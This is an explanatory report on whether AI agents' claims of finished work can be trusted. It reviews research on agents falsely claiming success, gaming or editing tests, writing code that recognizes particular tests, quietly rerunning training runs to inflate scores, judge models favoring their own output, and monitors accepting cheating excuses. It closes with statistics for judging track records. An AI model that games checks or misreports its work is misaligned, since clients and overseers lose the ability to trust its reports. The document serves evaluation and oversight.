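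Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, much as a client might go through a checklist. On two of the benchmarks a program could establish the right verdict, for instance by running a unit test on a piece of code. The researchers looked only at criteria that the work had failed and computed a ratio for each judge:

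> share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5, but close to 1 for several smaller models. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges had an average ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

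GPT-5 was a more accurate judge than its ratio suggests. It gave the right verdict on 97% of the coding criteria, the best of the twelve. A judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20 but makes few mistakes overall. The ratio also does not have to come from favoritism. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty and judge quality, but GPT-5's incorrect code may contain its own misunderstanding of the problem, which a control for difficulty would not remove.

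A third benchmark, which covers medical conversations, had more subjective criteria. Self-preference shifted models' scores on it by up to 10 points, enough to change their ranking.

More capable models do not seem to grade other models' work more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a 20-model study led by Jinming Yang, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

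If a model favors its own work, almost any other model would be a fairer judge. If it can't tell correct work from incorrect work on a task, the client needs a more capable judge or evidence that doesn't depend on judgment.

### Training to look finished

Agents may also inflate their grades because developers train them with rewards, and a grader can only reward the success it detects. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, describes the result: agents tried to predict which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones themselves, and declared the task done as soon as those passed.

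Fu takes a small example from Google DeepMind's work on a training method called MONA. An agent has to write a test and then a function that passes it. It learns to test only whether the function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes a correct test but is useless.

These agents guessed how a grader would judge them and did enough to satisfy it, without tampering with anyone's tests. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research call this tendency *reward seeking*. According to Fu, the two organizations followed a coding model through training that rewarded capability alone, and in later versions the model's honesty depended more on what it predicted the grader would reward. Because this compares versions of the same model, it is better evidence for the effect of training than Fu's own observations,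 which include no counts. Fu also considers the cause of early stopping unsettled.

Agents sometimes knowingly report inflated results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training a language model. Both struggled, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

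Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but either would have misled a client. After they removed the inflated part and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement in the human-written paper they used for comparison, and Fable 5's method achieved none.

The pressure to oversell should be greatest where graders have the least evidence to judge by. That would fit Greenblatt's suspicion that overselling is more common on long tasks that are hard to check.

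### Asking again, and supplying better evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask the agent whether it is sure. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for finished tasks, but related experiments are discouraging. Roytburg and colleagues had model judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, which reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, including the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the simple-instruction benchmark. A model that thinks longer about the same material may only find more reasons for its first answer.

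Refusing to let the agent stop seems to work better. Fu reports that a crude loop that sends the agent back to work can reduce early stopping considerably, but gives no figures. The agent does more of the job before anyone accepts its verdict, though the loop doesn't make it a better judge of its own work.

Clearer evidence can improve both an agent's work and its assessment of that work. Building a large program can produce thousands of lines of log, with the one important error somewhere in the middle. AnalysisAgent shortens each log to its first and last 1,000 characters plus any line that matches one of 70 known signs of failure. When Bouzenia and colleagues removed this filter and showed the model the raw logs, verified success on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 89% to 51%, and the gap between claimed and verified success widened from 8 to 15 percentage points.

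Tools help only if the agent uses them on the right thing. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an Anthropic engineering post from November 2025, lists two ways agents failed on projects that ran over several sessions. Agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end, and an agent starting a new session sometimes saw the earlier progress and declared the whole project finished.

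### Separating the builder from the grader

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which one agent builds a program and another grades it. Its engineer, Prithvi Rajasekaran (InfoQ, 2026), had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. In the new system, a planner turns a short request into a specification, a builder writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through it in a browser as a user would.

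Before each stage of work, the builder and evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. The agreement for one stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria. If the result falls below a threshold on any of the evaluator's grading standards, the stage fails and the builder gets a list of faults.

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to this three-agent system and to a single agent. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the planner had also made the project more ambitious, so the better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

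The evaluator was also too lenient at first. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable. It still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Anthropic claims only that making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

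Bouzenia and colleagues isolated the grader's effect more cleanly. The judge in AnalysisAgent is the same model as the builder, but it receives only a package of evidence and none of the builder's reasoning. They ran all 35 tasks on DeepSeek-V3.2 with this judge, without it, and with a judge model from another company.

| Version of AnalysisAgent | Claimed | Verified | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
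| Judge from the same model | 97% | 89% | $0.34 |
| Judge from a different model (Gemini) | 89% | 80% | $0.36 |
| No judge | 77% | 69% | $0.31 |

The judge added seven verified successes and cost about three cents a task. When it rejected a claim, the builder resumed work and often finished the task. But the judge barely made claims of success more trustworthy. About three of 34 claims were false with the judge, compared with about three of 27 without it, and the gap between claimed and verified success stayed at 8 points.

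The judge from another company did slightly worse than the judge that used the same model as the agent. That would be surprising if self-preference were the main problem, and it suggests that a fresh context mattered more here than a different model. But each version ran only once, and the three-task difference between the judges could easily be chance.

### Training a separate honest report

If training teaches agents to look successful, developers could reward honesty separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a *confession* that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it met each one, and anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so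 the first model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the counts were wrong. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to write answers that exploited the grader, and their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until they reported nearly every failure to follow instructions. This is good evidence that the model had information about its shortcuts that its answers left out.

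Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. For example, if the model broke instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore expose a shortcut the agent knows it took, but they offer little protection against an agent that misunderstands the task, such as the repair agent with the wrong idea of a duplicate. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and notes that it reveals bad behavior but doesn't prevent it.

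The method also works only if confessions go unpunished. If a client refused to pay whenever an agent confessed, and the developer trained the agent to earn more, that training would probably discourage honesty in the confession, as it would in the original report.

### Where self-checking helps

Self-checking is most useful before the agent hands over its work, when it can still fix what it finds. The benefit depends on how hard the task is for the model. When Anthropic moved its builder from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the newer model handled many jobs reliably alone, which made the separate evaluator an unnecessary expense for those jobs. The evaluator was still worth having on harder ones. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

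Old remedies can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it detected that it was running out of context. Engineers restarted the agent with a clean context and notes on the work so far. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so they could drop the restarts. A company that changes models should measure again how accurately its agent grades its own work, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

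An agent's report of failure is usually safer to act on than its report of success, but it can also be wrong. In one of the software analysis tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent ran the tool properly and found three real warnings. Because of an outdated status message, it then concluded that its environment had broken and never recognized that it had succeeded. A client who believed its report of failure would have paid for an unnecessary second attempt.

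## What do independent checks catch, and what do they miss?

A client can check an agent's claim that a task is done by looking at the final state, the log of the agent's actions, the results of tests the agent cannot edit, or the agent's account of its work. The final state is usually closest to what the client is paying for, and the agent's account is the easiest to get. A check's *detection rate* is the share of false completion claims it catches. False alarms matter too, because a check that rejected every claim would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

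### The final state

The query that counts duplicate orders checks the final state. It compares the database with what the client wanted, and the agent's message has no effect on the result.

Benchmarks can apply this kind of check to thousands of runs. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, each task specifies how the environment should look at the end, and a program compares the result with that specification. Advani examined 9,876 recorded tau2-bench runs by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The program had marked 1,730 of them as failed. Advani sorted these by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

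False successes therefore made up about 6% of all runs. If every successful run ended with a completion claim, roughly one claim in fourteen was false.

Agents reported 45% of their failures as successes in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and see whether the fix had worked. Agents may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can immediately contradict them, but the result does not isolate that cause, because it comes from one domain with 15 false successes and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

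Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated email, payment and music apps. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a program checks whether the right data changed. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. Advani excluded runs with no status and agent designs that always wrote "success". The models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so current agents could have a very different rate.

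Among the AppWorld failures, false success was more common on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). Easy tasks may fail less often, but when one does fail, the agent is unlikely to tell the client.

Checking the state takes little effort, but someone must first define the correct state. A single query is enough to do this for the duplicate orders, while tau2-bench needed a definition for every task. Open-ended research has no correct final state to compare with.

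A state check also passes corrupt successes, where the agent breaks the rules to reach the right result. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues found a breach of procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark.

### The action log

An agent can also produce the correct answer without doing the work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a detector to look for this in the action logs of several models on 97 tasks. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models skipped the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half its runs. Among runs recorded as passing the benchmark's own check, the detector flagged one of 22 by Opus and ten of 21 by GPT-Sol.

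In most of these cases, the agent's answer matched the reference value, but the value did not appear in the output of any code the agent had run or in anything it had read. To test the detector, the researchers inserted correct values into runs it had already cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing had produced the value, and only two of 45 in which executed code had written it. This suggests that log checks can be accurate when they are limited to a narrow question, such as where a number came from.

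An agent's log sometimes already shows that the task failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 coding requests that agents had failed. In at least 43 of them, the agent had run a test that later failed in grading, and that test was failing the last time it appeared in the log. A short program could have found those cases with very little computation by searching the logs for unresolved test failures.

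A passing test is much less useful if the agent wrote it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and nearly three-quarters of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests, probably because the agent was building on its own mistake. Failing self-tests were not a strong signal either, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

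Broad questions, such as whether an agent cheated, are harder to answer from a log. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch, gave them internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine model judges from three model families looked for violations. By majority vote, they flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, so a client who used only one judge could have got a very different count.

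Reading whole logs takes a person's time or a model's tokens. A model with detailed instructions can do fairly well, as Yang and colleagues' detector did, but it can check only what the log contains. The log can show that the agent sent the refund request and received a confirmation even if the customer still doesn't have the money.

### Tests the agent cannot edit

Tests are easy to repeat, and their results don't depend on how confident the agent sounds. But someone has to write them first, and they cover only the behavior people thought to test.

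*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) showed how an agent can pass sound tests without delivering what the client asked for. The Microsoft researchers gave two coding agents an existing table component for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in a different framework. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to deliver a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can import.

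A library does nothing until a program uses it, so the 222 tests operated a demo application that the agent also had to write. A correct library with a demo that used it would pass every test. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

The researchers ran each model three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents never saw the tests, and the researchers scored their work afterwards. In the second, the agents could run the tests, but the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance.

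| Model and condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with parts of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tests | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests without warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests with warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests without warning | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

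Agents without the tests wrote genuine but incomplete libraries. Scores were almost perfect when agents had the tests, but in five runs by GPT-5.5 and two by Claude, the agent put some of the working code directly into the demo, and the library's own version of features such as sorting or column resizing was missing or unused. The one GPT-5.5 agent that had access to the tests but never ran them scored 161 and wrote a real library.

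Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they replaced the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library with code that did nothing, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. Its final message described a finished reimplementation and reported "222 passed", although its recorded score was 221.

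This was one task with 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that work can score nearly perfectly even when the product is missing. The client could guard against this by writing a small program that imports the library and testing that program instead. The researchers had to build six such programs by hand to score the runs without tests, which gives some idea of the effort involved.

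Ordinary bug fixes can also pass incomplete tests. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 29.6% of fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the correct fix.

### When passing a test means breaking the rules

The tests in *Building to the Test* agreed with the task, but in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by altering an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the instructions and, in the main experiments, to stop and report any flawed test. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate measured cheating.

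Among tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with one altered answer.

Some agents edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden it. Others found cleverer ways around the tests. One test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string. Another agent counted how many times a test had called a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

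Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still write code that recognized a particular test. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt's wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% under one prompt to 1% under the strictest.

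Zhong and colleagues then asked Claude models to find the cheating in the recorded runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects. In one case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated option names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that still preferred the old name, because the altered test required it, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitoring model accepted the explanation.

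Later results suggest that the tendency depends heavily on training and circumstances. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the shorter ImpossibleBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. The researchers had first trained some versions to follow a set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. These versions also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

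Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems, separate from ImpossibleBench. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

An impossible task leaves an agent no honest way to pass, so these percentages don't carry over to normal work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on ordinary benchmark tasks. On SWE Atlas, it found five in 50 passes by Fable 5, one in 50 by Fable 5.1 and none in 41 by GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench, it found ten in 78 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 68 by GPT-6 Astra. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), fourteen current models made 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks, and penalizing deliberate cheating changed the scores of only eight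 attempts. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones.

That conclusion is probably too broad, since an agent that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may cheat often when a shortcut is easier to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the seven agents it tested took them in 21% to 76% of runs.

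Cheating can make test results hard to interpret. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with that set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Agents may also try to learn how they are scored, so a test that once worked can stop being useful even if nobody changes it.

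### The agent's account

Many companies have no reference state or hidden tests, so they give a model judge the record of the agent's work and ask whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested this approach on tau2-bench with five judge models. The judges read conversations between agents and simulated customers, including the results of the agents' tool calls, but could not inspect the database.

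Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 1 means the judge always ranks such pairs correctly, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means it tends to rank them backwards.

The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58. Neither going through a checklist nor having the full specification of what the agent should have done helped the judges.

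The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence that the task was done. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent used phrases such as "has been processed" than when it admitted the problem. A judge that works this way penalizes agents for reporting failure honestly.

Much simpler programs did better than a model judge. Advani trained text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, on runs with known outcomes. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. Each verdict took about a millisecond, compared with roughly four seconds for a model judge.

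Advani also reports that inspecting the 10% of runs the classifier ranked most suspicious would find 72% of false successes, compared with only 13% using the best judge's ranking. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can find only about a fifth of them by selecting a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so it is fairer to compare the judge's AUROC of 0.64 with the classifier's 0.83.

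The classifiers have their own weaknesses. At that 10% inspection rate, half of the alarms were false. A classifier trained on airline tasks and used on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in confident language, both judges and classifiers changed their verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases. Developers who used such a classifier as a training reward might only teach agents to avoid suspicious words.

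On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but these scores don't show how well either detects failure, because every run in the comparison had failed. The AUROC measured how well they separated failures reported as success from failures reported as failure. A perfect judge would have rated every run a failure and scored about 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 doesn't help a client, because the status field already shows which agents claimed success.

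Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower as a judge, between 0.27 and 0.37, so it tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures. These records contained only a list of actions, with no closing message. Advani attributes the low scores to judges taking long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data.

All five judge models are old, and current models may do better, especially with better evidence. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed chip designs written in code. Simulations had shown which designs were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. These reviewers examined the work itself, whereas Advani's judges had only a record of what the agent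 did and wrote. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the improvement came from better evidence and how much from newer models.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and 30% still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding model and a reviewing model from the same family are close to the second case, because they share training data and blind spots. The problem is worse when the reviewer has no separate specification, because it can compare the code only with itself.

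In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judge started from a fresh context and did not know which model had written the answer. The models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that fooled every model. A preference for a familiar name can't account for this, but it would make sense if a model repeated the same misunderstanding when judging its own answer.

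*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly found, across model families, that a checker accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them.

Even a different company's model is only partly independent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%.

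The mixed pair beat the same-model pair, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the pieces that allowed a comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another company, scored below Claude reviewing its own work in the original session. Song also found that Claude's fresh sessions did better than the other models on code but worse on tutorials.

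These results are tentative. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the original outputs, and an automatic matching program decided which errors each reviewer had found. Song also chose one of the best pairs available to report. Even so, the best pair missed 65 of the 150 planted errors, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

More capable models may share more of their mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, which mostly used multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger, more accurate models, the ones a client would most want as checkers.

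### What makes a check independent

An independent check needs *separate evidence*, meaning something other than the agent's account of its work. Neither a person nor a judge from another company has it if they read only "Fixed, all tests pass." The 222 tests in *Building to the Test* provided only partly separate evidence. The agents couldn't alter the tests, but they had written the demo the tests ran on.

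It also needs *separate control*, meaning the agent cannot set the result. Separate control defines a structural check. ImpossibleBench shows what can happen when an agent can edit the tests.

The last requirement is *separate errors*. If the client asks the repair agent's own model to write the protected query, the query may repeat the repair's mistaken idea of what counts as a duplicate, even with separate evidence and separate control. A different model reduces this risk, and a person who knows the orders may reduce it further. Systems that make human voters the final arbiters rely on people making different mistakes from models, though voters can share mistakes too.

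Few checks fully meet all three conditions, and one that does can still be inaccurate. Clients can measure accuracy directly by planting known faults, as Song did with errors and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* did with unsupported answers. A company could put twenty duplicate orders of different kinds into a copy of its database, record a false claim that they are gone, and count how many the check finds. It should also run the check on a clean copy to count false alarms. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the company thought to plant, and the check will probably miss a larger share of the kinds it didn't anticipate.

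## What does an accurate track record show about the next task?

Suppose the repair agent has made 300 completion claims and an independent check has confirmed every one. Sellers can forge or inflate such records, but assume this one is accurate. A company about to assign job 301 wants to know how likely the next completion claim is to be false. Here a *failure* means a false completion claim, so jobs the agent reported as unfinished don't count as failures.

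### What 300 clean jobs prove

If the agent fails on each job with probability *p*, and the jobs are independent, the chance of *n* jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 2% of the time would complete 300 jobs without a failure only about once in 400 attempts, so a record of 300 such jobs makes a 2% failure rate implausible. The same record doesn't rule out a 0.5% failure rate, because an agent with that rate would achieve it 22% of the time.

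Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a one-in-twenty chance of occurring:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. The 300 clean jobs support the claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 jobs would take about 30,000 clean jobs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

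Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of the claim that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. AI developers sometimes leave out the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% with no denominator may not even mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded it.

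The rule of three does not give the probability that job 301 will fail. For that, the company needs a starting belief about *p*, which it then updates by Bayes' rule. If it begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next *m* jobs are all clean is

> ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For one more job this is 301/302, so the chance of failure is about 0.33%. That is lower than 1% because it averages over the possible failure rates, whereas the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit. Under the same starting belief, the company can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so the two methods agree on the bound.

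Under the formula, the chance that the next 300 jobs are all clean is only 301/601, or about half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise concluded that software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

### When the target is very strict

Engineers met this limit before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

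Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody can establish this level of reliability from a feasible amount of testing unless they already have strong grounds to believe in it. Those grounds might include how engineers built the system or its similarity to older ones. Assessors can rarely turn such evidence into a precise starting belief, and one chosen for convenience could determine their conclusion.

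Later researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives figures for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe takes 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles.

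Bishop and colleagues suggest asking instead how much further operation the record supports. If an assessor starts out 82% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, then after any period of clean operation they can be 95% confident that the next period of the same length will also be clean. If they start out 92% sure, they can be 95% confident of a clean period five times as long as the one already observed. After 300 clean jobs, the company that began with no view about its agent can be 95% confident of only about 15 more.

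Strong confidence that a language model is free of faults is hard to justify when the model handles open-ended work. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence even for self-driving cars on ordinary roads. But the gradual approach does not require confidence about a system's whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how it can work for aircraft. About a thousand test flights are too few to predict the safety of a hundred million flights, but they may be enough to predict the safety of a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass safely, they become evidence about the next six months with a larger fleet.

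A track record is much more useful for detecting a bad agent than for proving that an agent is excellent. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on about one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. After 300 flights without an accident, that risk falls to about one in 18,000, because a bad model would probably have had an accident by then. Similarly, a few hundred jobs without a failure can rule out a very unreliable agent, but they are far too few to prove a failure rate of one in a million.

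### Different jobs

These calculations assume that the next job comes from the same mix of work as the earlier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single reliability, because each user brings a different mix. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of small jobs and 20% of large ones. It will fail on about 0.7% of jobs for a client whose jobs are 99% small, and about 10% for a client with equal numbers of each.

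A fault may therefore stay hidden until someone uses the software differently. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults would each appear, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Those faults hardly mattered to typical customers, but a customer with unusual needs might have run into one every week.

Past jobs may also be too similar to count as separate evidence. Suppose the agent's 300 jobs were 30 repairs for each of ten companies, and each outcome depended only on whether the agent understood that company's database. All 30 repairs for a company would then succeed or fail together, so the record would contain ten independent trials instead of 300. The rule of three is too rough for ten trials, but solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Real jobs are seldom so closely linked, but Salako and Muhammad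 cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can considerably change what an assessor may conclude.

### One large job after many small ones

Suppose a different agent has claimed to have finished 1,000 small repairs, and 990 of those claims were true. The company now wants the agent to move the whole order system to new software. This job has 100 parts, each about the size of a small repair, and the agent's final claim of "done" is true only if every part is finished.

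An agent's 99% record on small repairs is compatible with almost any chance of finishing all 100 parts of a larger job. If the parts fail independently at the old rate of 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If they all depend on one thing, such as whether the agent understands the old database, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as high as 99%. It could also be far below 37%, because the agent has to keep the parts consistent with each other and remember decisions it made hours earlier, and none of the small repairs tested that.

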